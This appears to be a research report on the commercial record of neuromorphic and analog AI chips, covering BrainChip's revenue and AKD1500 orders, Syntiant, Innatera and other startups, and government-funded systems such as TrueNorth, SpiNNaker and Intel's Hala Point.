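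Revenue peaked in 2022 because of license fees. Companies pay these fees for the right to build the Akida design into their own chips, and usually pay royalties later if those chips sell. BrainChip earned $4.0 million from licenses, $0.6 million from development services and $0.4 million from products that year, according to The Motley Fool's *Brainchip share price higher despite US$22m loss* (2023). Almost all of this revenue came in the first six months, and BrainChip's *Half-Year Report* (2022) attributes the increase to its partnership with MegaChips, a Japanese chip company.

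In the second half of 2022, revenue fell to $240,000, with no new license revenue. Lantier (2023), an analyst at Zacks who had expected $5.6 million, concluded that many of the early licenses had not led to further commercial deployments. Revenue fell again in the first half of 2023, to $115,606. BrainChip (2023) attributed this to the volatility of early commercialization and to several customers delaying their evaluations. The company later called 2023 a "transitional year" in which it had concentrated on Akida 2.0, the second version of the design (BrainChip, 2024).

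Customers may well have been waiting for the new version. But if MegaChips had been selling large numbers of chips containing Akida, royalties should have offset part of the fall. In August 2026, BrainChip still described royalties as a future opportunity.

The recovery in 2025 came mainly from customers paying BrainChip's engineers to adapt or study its technology. These development services brought in $1,004,395 of the $1,023,579 total in the first half of the year, according to BrainChip's *Appendix 4D and Half-Year Financial Report* (2025). One $1.8 million project for the US Air Force Research Laboratory uses Akida to analyze radar signals. The defense company Raytheon is BrainChip's main subcontractor on that project.

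### What customers paid for in 2026

Licenses were again the largest source of revenue in the first half of 2026:

- Licenses brought in $613,826, or 50 percent.
- Development services brought in $498,557, or 41 percent.
- Products brought in $110,362, or 9 percent.

The license fees probably came from EDGEAI, ASICLAND or both. BrainChip delivered the Akida 2.0 design files to EDGEAI, which plans to use them in chips for smart meters, and signed a license with ASICLAND, a South Korean chip-design company. Most of BrainChip's revenue still comes from a few customers. About 80 percent came from customers that each accounted for more than a tenth of the total.

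The $110,362 in product sales is too little for Akida chips to have been going into mass-produced devices. It would buy about 220 evaluation boards at $500 each, or 5,500 chips at $20 each. But BrainChip had received only 2,000 production chips of its new model by the end of June and did not expect commercial shipments until the second half of the year, so most of the sales were probably boards and sample chips for testing. Product sales were much higher in 2022, at $446,000 for the full year.

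BrainChip spent $2.6 million on sales and marketing in the same six months, more than twice its revenue. Its sales and marketing staff had grown from 9 to 18 in a year. The company clearly expects much larger sales.

### The AKD1500 and its buyers

These hopes depend on the AKD1500, a chip that takes over AI tasks from a device's main processor. BrainChip says it uses less than a watt. Until October 2025 the AKD1500 was a reference design, which customers could test but not buy in volume. BrainChip then decided to manufacture it, after what it described as strong interest from defense, aerospace and medical customers.

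The first 2,000 production chips arrived in the second quarter of 2026. BrainChip's *Quarterly Activities Report and Appendix 4C* (2026) put the full run at about 60,000, with the rest due by the end of September. The run was slightly smaller than planned because the yield (the share of manufactured chips that work) was lower than expected, and BrainChip had not yet found the cause. A low yield raises the cost of each working chip, but the shortfall is unlikely to limit sales while supply exceeds known orders by so much.

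BrainChip has named buyers for 11,200 of the chips, a little under a fifth of the run. Parsons, an American defense contractor, ordered 10,000 in late 2025 as part of a multi-year supply agreement. Nex Novus ordered 1,200 for a product that evaluates data from several sensors, an order that BrainChip's *Annual Report 2025* calls "modest." BrainChip also set aside more than 2,000 chips for its own evaluation hardware, including a card for desktop and industrial computers that it launched in September (BrainChip, 2026).

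According to a summary of the company's results call on Investing.com's *Brainchip Holdings Ltd (BRN)* page, BrainChip has sold 25 percent of its AKD1500 inventory. That would be about 15,000 chips if it refers to the whole production run, which is plausible if the figure includes undelivered orders. The summary gives the company's cash in the wrong currency, so the 25 percent figure may also be unreliable.

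Several other companies have bought or licensed Akida, but most are still developing or testing their products.

| Company | What it is doing with Akida | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Parsons | Adding AKD1500 chips to defense systems | 10,000 chips ordered |
| Nex Novus | Adding AKD1500 chips to a sensor product | 1,200 chips ordered |
| Frontgrade Gaisler | Building a chip for spacecraft | Licensed in 2024; in development |
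| EDGEAI | Building chips for smart meters | Design files delivered in 2026 |
| ASICLAND | Offering Akida in custom chips | Licensed in May 2026 |
| Onsor | Making glasses that predict epileptic seizures | In development |
| Chelpis | Securing industrial robots | Bought older AKD1000 chips for testing |

Onsor's glasses show most clearly why a customer might want such a chip. They read the wearer's brain activity, run a prediction network on an AKD1500 all day on one battery charge, and adjust to each user over time. BrainChip reports more than 95 percent accuracy, but that comes mostly from Onsor's network and data, and another chip could run a similar network. Akida's contribution would be the battery life, but BrainChip has not said how long a charge would last with a rival chip.

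Selling all 60,000 chips at an ordinary price of $20 each would bring in $1.2 million, about the same as BrainChip's total revenue in the first half of 2026. To cover a year of losses at the current rate, BrainChip would have to charge about $400 per chip. It therefore needs much larger repeat orders, or licensees that sell millions of their own chips.

### Is this launch different?

BrainChip argues that customers can only now buy what they need. Sean Hehir, its chief executive, conceded at the May 2026 shareholder meeting that "our execution did not consistently translate into the commercial outcomes we expected," but argued that 2025 had laid the groundwork. He said customers who had been exploring the technology now wanted something they could ship, and BrainChip could offer them production chips, licenses, circuit boards and ready-made designs for uses such as radar.

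This argument has some merit. A manufacturer won't design a part into a product unless it knows it can get the part for years, and a reference design doesn't guarantee that. The Parsons agreement includes commitments on continued supply, which BrainChip could hardly have made for the AKD1500 before deciding to manufacture the chip.

But BrainChip had a production chip four years earlier. In the first half of 2022, its manufacturing partner, SocioNext, tested the first Akida chip, the AKD1000, and classified the chips as "Production Chips" rather than engineering samples. BrainChip's October 2022 quarterly report, which a user copied into the forum thread *BRN Discussion Ongoing*, describes the company as the "world's first commercial producer of neuromorphic artificial intelligence chips." Customers paid it $0.1 million in the quarter the report covers. By August 2023 the company was calling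 itself a producer of neuromorphic "IP," meaning designs for license, and by 2026 of neuromorphic "technology."

BrainChip's wording changed with its strategy, which moved from chips to licenses and then to both. Licensing is not new either, since it brought in more in 2022 than BrainChip earned from all sources in the next three and a half years. The AKD1500 did not sell before mid-2026 because it was not available in volume, but that does not explain why so few customers bought the AKD1000 or why the early licenses brought in so little afterwards.

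By the end of 2025, BrainChip had spent $2.0 million developing its new chip, the AKD1500, for production, and had recorded the money as an asset. It then wrote the asset down to zero because the timing of any benefit was too uncertain. Management said it remained confident that the chip would pay off.

Van der Made asked shareholders for patience by comparing BrainChip with Nvidia, which he said took 30 years to reach its turning point. His slides compared the growth of several companies that eventually became very successful, but left out those that waited just as long and failed. Nvidia also had hundreds of millions of dollars in annual sales within seven years of its founding, long before its AI boom.

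### Market value, cash and the next chip

Investors have become much less optimistic. BrainChip's shares traded at A$1.16 in February 2022, when the company was reporting what it called its most successful year, according to The Motley Fool's *Brainchip (ASX:BRN) share price sinks 7% as 'Most successful year in history'* (2022). By December 2, 2026, they had fallen 92 percent, to A$0.094. That price values the company at about A$214 million, or roughly $147 million at the exchange rate in its mid-2026 accounts. That is still about 70 times its revenue over the most recent 12 months on record, so shareholders are paying almost entirely for future sales.

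BrainChip had $20.3 million in cash at the end of June 2026. In the second quarter it received $149,000 from customers and paid $5.1 million to suppliers and employees. At that rate the money would last until about August 2027. The company raised about A$38 million in late 2025 by selling shares at A$0.175, but those shares have since lost almost half their value, which will make it harder to sell more. An agreement that let BrainChip sell new shares to the investment firm LDA Capital also ended in June. BrainChip had used it less than it had promised, and owed a fee of A$1 million.

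In May, Hehir promised to bring a generative AI product to market in the second half of 2026. By August, BrainChip was planning only internal demonstrations before the end of the year. In October it was advertising a processor design called Sequora, which chipmakers can license to run generative AI on devices without an internet connection (BrainChip's *Sequora IP*).

The company is also working on the AKD2500, a chip based on Akida 2.0, and spent $1.3 million on it in the first half of 2026. In August it still expected the tape-out in early December, but as of December 5 it was not clear whether this had happened. The first production AKD1500 chips arrived up to eight months after the decision to manufacture them. At a similar pace, the AKD2500 would arrive in the summer of 2027, about when BrainChip's cash would run out.

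## Has any other company sold these chips in volume?

Syntiant, a California company founded in 2017, has shipped tens of millions of AI processors, far more than Mythic, Rain or BrainChip. But Syntiant gave up on analog computing in 2019, and the processors it sells are digital. No company appears to have sold an analog AI chip in similar numbers, though several companies publish so little that a modest success could have gone unnoticed.

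### Why Syntiant gave up on analog

Syntiant, like Mythic, first tried analog computing in flash memory. Its chief executive, Kurt Busch, told Clarke in *CEO interview* that the flash cells were meant to hold two levels of charge, and Syntiant's engineers found it hard to distinguish 256. Temperature was a bigger problem, he said, because it affects how flash behaves. In 2019 Syntiant switched to a digital design that keeps the memory right next to the arithmetic circuits, so the weights still move, but only a short distance.

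Mythic did fit 256 levels into a flash cell, so the first problem was solvable. But in January 2021, six months before Mythic's first chip was available even for evaluation, Syntiant (2021) announced that it had shipped more than 10 million NDP100 and NDP101 processors for products such as earbuds, phones and laptops. TechInsights' *Ambient Scientific*, a review of a competing chip, classes this processor family as digital.

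Syntiant's processors mostly listen for sounds such as a wake word or breaking glass while the rest of the device sleeps. *Syntiant brings always-on AI to StepX Neo* (Peddie, 2026) describes a recent example, a phone from the Chinese company StepFun. Its Syntiant NDP120 chip listens through six microphones and wakes the phone's main processor only when an application needs it. Syntiant says the chip can listen for speech on less than 500 microwatts. At that rate, it would use less than a thousandth of a typical phone battery's charge in a day.

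The networks involved are tiny. The NDP120 has 896 kilobytes of memory for weights, enough for about 900,000 weights of 8 bits each. Mythic's M1 holds almost 90 times as many. Because the whole network fits on Syntiant's chip, the device doesn't need to fetch weights from a separate memory. Analog computing therefore has less of an advantage in the part of the market where Syntiant succeeded.

### A small AI business inside a microphone company

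Syntiant's overall revenue makes its AI business look much larger than it is. In December 2024 it bought the consumer microphone business of Knowles, an American electronics company, along with factories in China and Malaysia. Syntiant (2024) gave the price as $150 million in cash and shares. Blackwood's *Syntiant files for edge AI IPO* puts it at $114.4 million, possibly because the shares were valued differently.

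Syntiant's revenue rose from $13.6 million in 2024 to $271.8 million in 2025, according to Quartr's *Syntiant (SYTN) Registration filing summary* (2026). Blackwood reports that the acquired microphone business accounted for $263.9 million of the 2025 total, which leaves about $7.9 million for AI processors, software and models. AI revenue seems to have fallen by around 40 percent, or somewhat less if the 2024 total includes a few days of microphone sales. It recovered a little in early 2026, to about $2.5 million in the first quarter.

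That is still about four times what BrainChip earned in 2025, but it is not much for a company that has raised $311 million (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and lost $60.9 million in 2025. Some of the AI revenue doesn't come from chips. Busch told Clarke in 2023 that about half of the business was licensing software, which also runs on other companies' processors.

Low prices help explain how a company can ship so many chips and earn so little. Ambiq, which makes low-power digital processors for wearables and other small devices, sold its units for an average of about $1.80 each in 2024, based on the 42 million units and $76.1 million in sales reported in Quartr's *Ambiq Micro (AMBQ) Registration Filing summary* (2025).

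Syntiant filed for a US stock market listing on July 6, 2026 (Reuters, *Semiconductor and software company Syntiant Corp files for US IPO*, 2026). As of December 5, it was not clear whether the listing had gone ahead. The company's filing mentions more than a billion sensors shipped in 2025, but these should not be counted as AI chips.

### Innatera's mixed chip

Innatera, a Dutch spinoff from Delft University of Technology, is trying to bring analog spiking circuits to the mass market. Its chip, Pulsar, combines analog and digital neuromorphic circuits with a conventional AI accelerator and an ordinary processor core. It measures 2.6 by 2.8 millimeters and costs less than $5 when bought in volume, according to Flaherty in *Innatera claims world's first mass-market neuromorphic microcontroller for the sensor edge*.

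Innatera began shipping production chips to customers in 2025, according to its chief executive, Sumeet Kumar (Harold, *Interview with Innatera CEO Sumeet Kumar*). Joya Design has put Innatera's Pulsar chip in a module called EdgeCore, which manufacturers can build into baby monitors and smart-home devices (Semicon Leaders Asia, *Innatera and Joya Design Bring Neuromorphic Semiconductor Technology to Consumer Audio*). The chipmaker Analog Devices has used Pulsar in a robotic fingertip. As the finger slides over paper, plastic, foam or wood, a network of about 200 neurons identifies the material with 98 percent accuracy, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Innatera Put a 200-Neuron Brain in a Robot Finger* (2026).

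Innatera has not said how many chips it has sold. In November 2026 it announced that engineers could buy evaluation hardware from the distributor DigiKey (Innatera, 2026). Sales started in Europe, with other markets due by the end of the year (Peddie, 2026, *Innatera opens Pulsar to sensor developers*), so many potential customers are only now able to test the chip. Innatera aims to have its processors in a billion sensors and devices by 2030 (Roos, 2024, *Innatera bags another €5M for neuromorphic edge AI processor*). That would take about 250 million chips a year from 2027, six times what Ambiq sold in 2024.

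When Innatera launched Pulsar, it claimed the chip used 500 times less energy than conventional AI processors. The reported saving for the fingertip is a factor of 25 over a conventional neural processor. The smaller number is more useful to a buyer because it is for a particular task. Neither number shows how much the analog circuits contributed, since Pulsar also contains digital spiking circuits that could account for some of the saving.

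### Cameras that report only changes

Prophesee and SynSense sell event-based image sensors, in which each pixel sends a signal only when the light reaching it changes. Prophesee, founded in Paris in 2013, mainly sells sensors that other companies connect to their own processors. SynSense, founded in Zurich in 2017, puts a sensor and a spiking processor with about 328,000 neurons on one chip, called Speck, which uses about 5 milliwatts. The processor is digital, according to neural-loop's *Speck*.

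Prophesee originally intended its technology mostly for smartphone cameras. In October 2024, after raising €126 million, it filed for insolvency because its next funding round was taking longer than expected (F4News' *Prophesee files for insolvency [Updated]* (2025)). It kept operating under a French court procedure for rescuing insolvent companies, and found new investors. In December 2025 it appointed Jean Ferré to replace its co-founder Luca Verre as chief executive (Prophesee, 2025).

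Prophesee now concentrates on defense, security and industry. In 2026 it raised another €20 million and launched Mantara, a system that detects drones around places such as airports and prisons. Its sensors are also in industrial cameras from IDS and in eye-tracking glasses from 7invensun, which sample the wearer's eye movements up to 1,000 times a second. These specialized products are unlikely to sell in the numbers that phones do.

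SynSense's Speck chip had entered mass production by 2023, and the company named BMW as a partner, according to IMV Europe's *Funding accelerates mass production event based imaging tech*. SynSense raised $10 million that March and expected a further round to reach about $29 million (Biometric Update's *SynSense raises new funding for 3D edge vision chips*). Mass production means that a factory can make the chip in quantity, but SynSense has not published unit sales. The partnership also does not mean that the chip is in BMW's cars.

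### Aspinity and GrAI Matter Labs

Aspinity, based in Pittsburgh, offers the closest analog counterpart to Syntiant's processors. Its AML100 chip also detects voices, alarms and breaking glass, but it analyzes the sound with analog circuits, so the device's digital processors can stay in sleep mode until it detects something. The company had raised $19 million by its most recent known funding round, Clarke reported in *Analog AI startup Aspinity gains Korean automotive investor*.

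Aspinity faced the same kind of problem that drove Syntiant away from analog. Moyer writes in *Aspinity Tackles Analog Variability* that differences in manufacturing and operating conditions had plagued other analog AI efforts. Aspinity planned volume production for the end of 2022. eeNews Europe's *Aspinity signs new CEO for low power analog AI processor* later described the chip as "entering volume production" and listed deals with the chipmakers Infineon and Renesas. It is unclear how many chips followed or what products they went into.

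GrAI Matter Labs designed a digital neuromorphic chip, GrAI VIP, to process sensor data inside robots and industrial equipment. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, bought it in October 2023. Roos's *Grai Matter Labs quietly snapped up by Snap* cites French press reports that GrAI sold itself because it could not find funding in Europe. Its chief executive became a director of hardware engineering at Snap, which may have wanted the engineers more than the chip. EE Times, excerpted in climateerinvest's *FrenchTech* (2024), called the sale a "rare exit" for an edge AI chip startup, so most such startups did worse.

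### Did small tasks or digital circuits make the difference?

| Company and chip | What it does | Computation | Money raised | Known sales | Named products | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntiant NDP series | Listens for words and sounds | Digital | $311 million | Tens of millions of processors | StepX Neo phone | Filed for a stock market listing |
| Innatera Pulsar | Interprets sensor signals | Both | Almost €20 million by July 2024; was seeking more | No figures | Joya EdgeCore module | Selling evaluation hardware |
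| SynSense Speck | Senses and interprets movement | Digital, with an analog sensor | At least $10 million | No figures | None known | Unclear |
| Prophesee event sensors | Report changes in a scene | Sensor, not an AI processor | About €146 million | No figures | 7invensun glasses, IDS cameras | Recovering from insolvency |
| GrAI Matter Labs GrAI VIP | Processes sensor data in machines | Digital | Unclear | No figures | None known | Owned by Snap |
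| Aspinity AML100 | Listens for voices, alarms and breaking glass | Analog | $19 million | No figures | None known | Unclear |

The known volume sales came from chips for small, always-on tasks. Besides Syntiant, femtoAI shipped more than 100,000 of its low-power AI chips in 2025, and NewSound sells hearing aids that contain them (Business Wire). Aspinity, Innatera, SynSense and BrainChip also designed chips for sensors with little available power, but none has reported sales anywhere near Syntiant's.

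Syntiant is the main evidence that digital designs sell better. Rain also switched to digital and still failed, while SynSense, GrAI Matter Labs and BrainChip had digital processors but no known volume sales. Syntiant had other advantages too. According to Arm's *Syntiant*, by January 2021 the company had raised more than $65 million from investors including Amazon, and its technology was certified for Amazon's Alexa assistant. Its funding was more than three times Aspinity's known total. Syntiant also put great effort into the networks that run on its chips. To detect breaking windows, it collected thousands of recordings and trained networks to ignore similar noises, such as a plate breaking. About three-quarters of its employees worked on software, Busch told Clarke.

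Some evidence suggests that customers would have chosen Syntiant's chips on power consumption alone. TechInsights compared them with the GPX-5, a chip from the analog-computing startup Ambient Scientific. Syntiant's chip used about 140 microwatts to listen for keywords, while Ambient's used ten times as much and needed a separate flash memory for its program. Ambient's chip can also handle much heavier work, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between analog and digital circuits. But a manufacturer that only needed wake-word recognition would have had little reason to choose the analog chip.

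Aspinity and Innatera are the only companies in the table whose AI processors compute with analog circuits, so the lack of sales figures matters most for them. Either could have sold a hundred thousand chips without outsiders noticing, since at a few dollars each those sales would bring in only a few hundred thousand dollars. Sales in the tens of millions would be much harder to miss, because startups usually publicize such milestones to attract customers and investors, as Syntiant did when it reached 10 million.

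## What did government programs produce?

Government programs have produced several working neuromorphic computers and one company that sells them, SpiNNcloud of Dresden, now called Sparxity. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, put about $53 million into IBM's TrueNorth chip, which met its technical target but found few buyers. European research money paid for much of SpiNNaker, the design behind SpiNNcloud's systems. Intel developed its Loihi chips itself and supplied the largest Loihi system to Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons lab.

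All of these machines are digital. The main analog machine from a public program, BrainScaleS in Heidelberg, is a research tool that nobody sells. Most of the programs set out to make research tools, so low sales don't mean they failed.

### TrueNorth

DARPA started its SyNAPSE program in 2008 to develop a chip that could do difficult perception and control tasks, such as recognizing objects or steering a robot, on very little energy. One target was a processor with a million neurons. Modha, who led the project at IBM, announced in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind* (2014) that IBM and its university partners had reached that target. DARPA had given the project about $53 million over four phases, according to eWeek's *IBM Unveils SyNAPSE Chip That Mimics the Human Brain*.

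TrueNorth has 4,096 small cores, each with 256 neurons, the memory that holds their connections, and the circuits that do the arithmetic. When a spike arrives, the core looks up which of its neurons receive it and updates their totals. Any neuron that fires can send its spike to another core. The weights stay in the core that uses them, and a core that receives no spikes does very little computation.

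The chip draws about 70 milliwatts in operation, according to HPCwire's *Brainy IBM Chip Packs One Million Neuron Punch* (2014). DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) claims that the chip used a hundredth of the energy of the best conventional systems on pattern-recognition benchmarks.

TrueNorth uses little power partly because it does little computation. Modha put its efficiency at 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt, where one operation is a spike crossing one connection. That comes to about 22 picojoules per operation and, at 70 milliwatts, about 3 billion operations a second. Nvidia's A100 needs about 211 picojoules per weight with a single user, but only 2.8 with 150. By this rough measure, TrueNorth is about ten times as efficient as an A100 handling one stream of input, but only about an eighth as efficient as one serving 150 users.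 The A100 has the advantage of coming out six years later, but it also multiplies much more precise numbers, which takes more energy. Still, the result fits the general pattern that such designs have their best chance in small devices.

IBM was looking for customers and partners when it launched TrueNorth, according to Electronics360's *IBM Seeks Customers for Neural Network Breakthrough*. The best-known buyers were government laboratories. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory bought a 16-chip system in 2016 under a $1 million contract. The Air Force Research Laboratory ordered a larger system with 64 million neurons, described in DatacenterDynamics' *US Air Force and IBM to build brain-inspired supercomputer*. Its 64 chips would together draw about 4.5 watts, excluding the surrounding electronics. DARPA had suggested putting TrueNorth in drones, ground robots and soldiers' equipment, but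 no such product appears to have followed.

IBM doesn't seem to have explained why TrueNorth sold so little, but the chip's design suggests why. IBM began work in 2008, four years before deep learning took over image recognition. By the time the chip was ready, most potential customers had networks whose units passed on ordinary numbers rather than spikes, and they would have had to retrain or convert them to use the chip.

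TrueNorth also limited each neuron to 256 inputs, while a unit in a conventional network may need thousands. To run a unit with 4,096 inputs, a programmer had to divide it among 16 neurons and use more neurons to combine their results. A customer would have done all this work to use one chip from one supplier.

### NorthPole drops the spikes

IBM's next chip from the same research group was much closer to a conventional AI processor. NorthPole, which IBM presented in October 2023, is digital and multiplies ordinary numbers of 2, 4 or 8 bits, so it can run networks trained with standard deep-learning methods. It keeps TrueNorth's arrangement of memory. Each of its 256 cores has its own memory, and the chip doesn't fetch weights from outside while it runs.

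On a standard image-recognition network, IBM measured its chip processing 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with a similar manufacturing process. That GPU was about six years old, but the energy saving is still large, and it didn't require spikes or analog circuits. This suggests that much of the benefit of a brain-inspired layout comes from storing weights close to the circuits that do the arithmetic, which an ordinary digital chip can also do.

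This layout limits the chip's capacity. NorthPole has 224 megabytes of memory, enough for about 450 million weights of 4 bits each if it held nothing else. A language model with 7 billion such weights would need at least 16 chips. In 2024 IBM ran a model with 3 billion weights on 16 chips and produced each token in less than a millisecond. That is very fast, but IBM has presented NorthPole as a research chip and doesn't appear to have announced any significant sales.

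### DARPA's turn to in-memory computing

DARPA has since funded chips that compute inside memory. One early grant, in 2018, gave $8.3 million to a team led by the University of Illinois, with Princeton University, Raytheon and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries as partners. *Illinois to lead $8.3 million initiative to design energy-efficient computing* (Gudeman, 2018) describes the goal as hardware for autonomous vehicles and other platforms that must interpret data from many sensors at once without overheating, sometimes while exposed to radiation in space.

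A larger program, OPTIMA, has a budget of $78 million. In March 2024 it awarded $18.6 million to Princeton and EnCharge AI, a startup that wants to sell analog in-memory processors (AIwire, 2024).

According to DARPA's *OPTIMA* page, existing in-memory designs need memory devices that are too large and use too much power for mobile equipment. The OPTIMA program therefore seeks a device that can store a value and multiply by it, takes up no more space than a single transistor, and can be made in ordinary chip factories. The usual kind of fast on-chip memory needs six transistors per bit, so it takes 48 transistors just to store one 8-bit weight.

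Mythic's flash cells already hold an 8-bit weight in about one transistor, but flash is slow to rewrite and eventually wears out. The version that Mythic licensed in 2026 survives 100,000 rewrites. At 50 tokens a second, a cell storing an intermediate result that changed with every token would reach that limit in about half an hour. Flash therefore suits fixed weights, and a chip needs some other memory for everything else. A transistor-sized cell that was quick to rewrite would be a real advance.

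It's too early to judge OPTIMA because DARPA has published its goals but, as far as is known, no results. A program like this can also succeed technically without leading to a product.

### SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS

European programs focused more on the brain itself. SpiNNaker grew out of a British research grant in the late 1990s, according to the University of Manchester's case study for REF 2021, the UK's national assessment of university research. The first full chip, with 18 processor cores, arrived in 2011. In October 2013 the Manchester group joined the Human Brain Project, a large European effort to understand and simulate the brain. The project ran for ten years and cost about €607 million, two-thirds of it from the EU. Neuromorphic computing was only one of its fields, so most of this money went to other work.

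SpiNNaker simulates neurons in software on small processors like those in phones. Each core handles a few hundred neurons and usually updates them every millisecond. When a neuron fires, its core sends a tiny message containing little more than the neuron's number. Routers on the chips copy the message to every core with neurons that receive that neuron's signals.

Communication is the hard part of simulating a brain. A brain sends enormous numbers of brief signals, each to thousands of places, while ordinary supercomputers work best when they exchange fewer, larger blocks of data. SpiNNaker's network lets a large machine simulate one second of brain activity in one second. Manchester's full SpiNNaker machine has a million cores.

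BrainScaleS, developed at Heidelberg University and also part of the Human Brain Project, represents each neuron with an analog circuit instead of calculating the neuron's behavior. The circuit's voltage rises and falls much like a living cell's and follows the same kind of equations, but the first version ran about 10,000 times faster than biology and the second about 1,000 times faster. A day of simulated activity takes about 9 seconds on the first version and 86 seconds on the second, compared with a full day on SpiNNaker.

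This speed is useful for studying learning, because changes in a brain's connections can take hours or days. But no two analog circuits are exactly alike, so researchers have to calibrate them, and the wiring fixes which equations a neuron can follow. On SpiNNaker, researchers can create a different kind of neuron by writing a new program.

SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS became the shared tools their funders wanted. Scientists can use both remotely through EBRAINS, the research infrastructure that the Human Brain Project left behind. Ward-Foxton (2024), in *SpiNNaker-Based Supercomputer Launches in Dresden*, reports that more than 60 research groups in more than 23 countries were using the first SpiNNaker. BrainScaleS has led to no commercial product, but sales would not measure its value to neuroscience anyway. Anyone estimating the cost of restricting analog chips would have to count such scientific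 use separately.

### SpiNNcloud turns research into a business

Manchester and TU Dresden developed a second chip, SpiNNaker2, as part of the Human Brain Project. It has 152 cores, compared with 18 in the first chip, and its circuits for machine learning let it run conventional neural networks as well as spiking ones. TU Dresden researchers founded SpiNNcloud in 2021 to sell the chip.

SpiNNaker 2 systems are built from circuit boards that hold 48 chips each, and a system with 90 boards has 656,640 cores, according to heise online's *Neuromorphic supercomputer SpiNNaker 2 can be rented in the cloud*. The first customers were Sandia, the Technical University of Munich and the University of Göttingen. In July 2025 Leipzig University ordered a system with about 650,000 cores to research new drugs (Silicon Saxony's *SpiNNcloud Expands in Germany with Leipzig University AI and HPC System* (2025)).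 SpiNNcloud has also supplied a machine to the University of Texas at San Antonio for the THOR consortium, which gives researchers access to unusual hardware.

The largest sale with a published price range came in October 2026, when the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany installed a 656,640-core system named JUBIS next to JUPITER, Europe's fastest conventional supercomputer (Peddie, 2026, *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Dresden AI chipmaker Sparxity closes Series A, taking funding to $90M*, values the JUBIS system at several million dollars. BrainChip earned less than that in all of 2025.

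Stanciuc reports that by November 2026 the company had more than 30 customers and had installed 12 racks of equipment. Its revenue quadrupled between 2024 and 2025, but it did not give the amounts, and fast growth is easier from a low base. In TU Dresden (2023), the company's technology chief had said that it would deliver its first systems to customers worldwide in 2024. The company has made more than 70,000 chips across three designs, but that isn't the number it has sold. The Leipzig and Jülich systems together contain only about 8,600.

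Public money has supported SpiNNcloud at almost every stage. The EU's regional development fund helped pay for the large SpiNNaker2 machine that TU Dresden launched in April 2025 (TU Dresden, 2025). Two months later the European Innovation Council, which funds startups for the EU, chose the company for €10 million in grants and investment, according to EBRAINS's *Brain-Tech in action*. Private investors have since become more important. The latest round brought the total raised to $90 million and included the investment arms of several companies, among them Lockheed Martin, which has also backed Mythic.

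In October 2026 SpiNNcloud changed its name to Sparxity and shifted its emphasis from brain simulation to sparse AI models, which use only a small part of their network for each task. Its next chips will skip the parts that a task doesn't need, and the company hopes they will run very sparse models up to 44 times faster. It claims that its current systems run some calculations 10 times faster and do certain machine-learning work with 18 times less energy.

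Ordinary GPUs can also skip large unused blocks of a network, and the software for today's biggest language models already uses this ability. Sparxity's advantage would have to come from skipping smaller, less regular unused parts, where a GPU still does a lot of unnecessary work. The value of that advantage will depend on which models its customers want to run.

### Intel's Loihi and Hala Point

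Intel's Loihi chips began as a corporate research project, and Intel has not published their cost. Like TrueNorth, they are digital and spiking. *Loihi 2 Advances Spiking R&D* (Wheeler, 2021) describes the second version as half the size of the first, with up to eight times as many neurons and a power draw of less than a watt. Loihi 2 also came with Lava, free software that lets researchers write programs for neuromorphic chips without having one.

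Intel lends its Loihi hardware to a research community instead of selling it to the public. The community had nearly 150 members in 2021, including Ford and Georgia Tech, according to insideHPC's *Intel Launches 2nd Loihi Neuromorphic Chip* (2021). Members' projects have included a robotic skin, a chip that identifies smells and an arm for children who use wheelchairs. Ericsson researchers have used Loihi to design AI models for telephone networks.

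Sandia became Intel's most important partner. In 2020 Intel signed a three-year agreement with the laboratory to test whether neuromorphic computing could help with very large problems. Intel expected to deliver a system that could exceed a billion neurons (Business Wire). Its largest system at the time, Pohoiki Springs, had 100 million neurons and used less than 500 watts.

Intel kept its promise by delivering Hala Point, which has 1.15 billion neurons, to Sandia in early 2024. According to Intel, the system is about the size of a microwave oven, has 128 billion connections and draws at most 2,600 watts. That is about 2.3 watts per million neurons, less than half the figure for Pohoiki Springs. Intel also reported more than 15 trillion operations per second per watt on conventional neural networks. Mythic's M1, an analog chip, performs about 8 trillion, though Intel's figure comes from a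 network in which most of the values were zero.

### What Sandia does with two neuromorphic computers

Sandia now has large systems from both Intel and SpiNNcloud. The SpiNNcloud system, Braunfels, went into service in 2025 and can simulate 150 to 180 million neurons, according to insideHPC's *SpiNNcloud Deploys Brain-Inspired Supercomputer at Sandia* (2025). Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System* (2025) says Sandia will explore how such computers could help with "the nation's most critical nuclear deterrence missions." The money comes from the program that pays for simulating nuclear weapons, which the United States has not tested since 1992.

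A weapons laboratory might want a brain-inspired computer for simulating physical objects. Engineers divide an object into many small pieces and solve equations that link each piece to its neighbors. In 2025 two Sandia researchers, Bradley Theilman and James Aimone, showed how to do this with spikes on Loihi 2. They gave each point in the object a group of neurons and connected only the groups for neighboring points. The neurons then exchanged spikes until their activity settled into a solution. Adding cores sped up the calculation almost in proportion, which is hard on ordinary supercomputers because their processors spend so much time waiting for data from one another.

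Another Sandia team put the wiring of an entire fruit fly brain on Loihi 2 in the same year. The model, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, fit on 12 chips. It ran orders of magnitude faster than simulations on conventional hardware, and the advantage grew when fewer neurons were active. A simulated brain is an unusually good match for the chip, so the result is weak evidence of how Loihi would perform on commercial AI.

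Both results are successes for a program meant to discover what neuromorphic computers are good for. But 12 chips are about 1 percent of Hala Point, and Sandia doesn't appear to have published a result that needed the whole machine. Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* mentions smarter gear for soldiers and rapid medical diagnoses as possible benefits, but both are still hopes.

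### Intel's plans in 2026

Intel has not announced a Loihi 3, although many websites report that it released one in early 2026. In July 2026, Intel's page *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities* still presented Loihi 2 and Hala Point as its latest systems, and gave the goal of turning research prototypes into "industry-leading products over the coming years."

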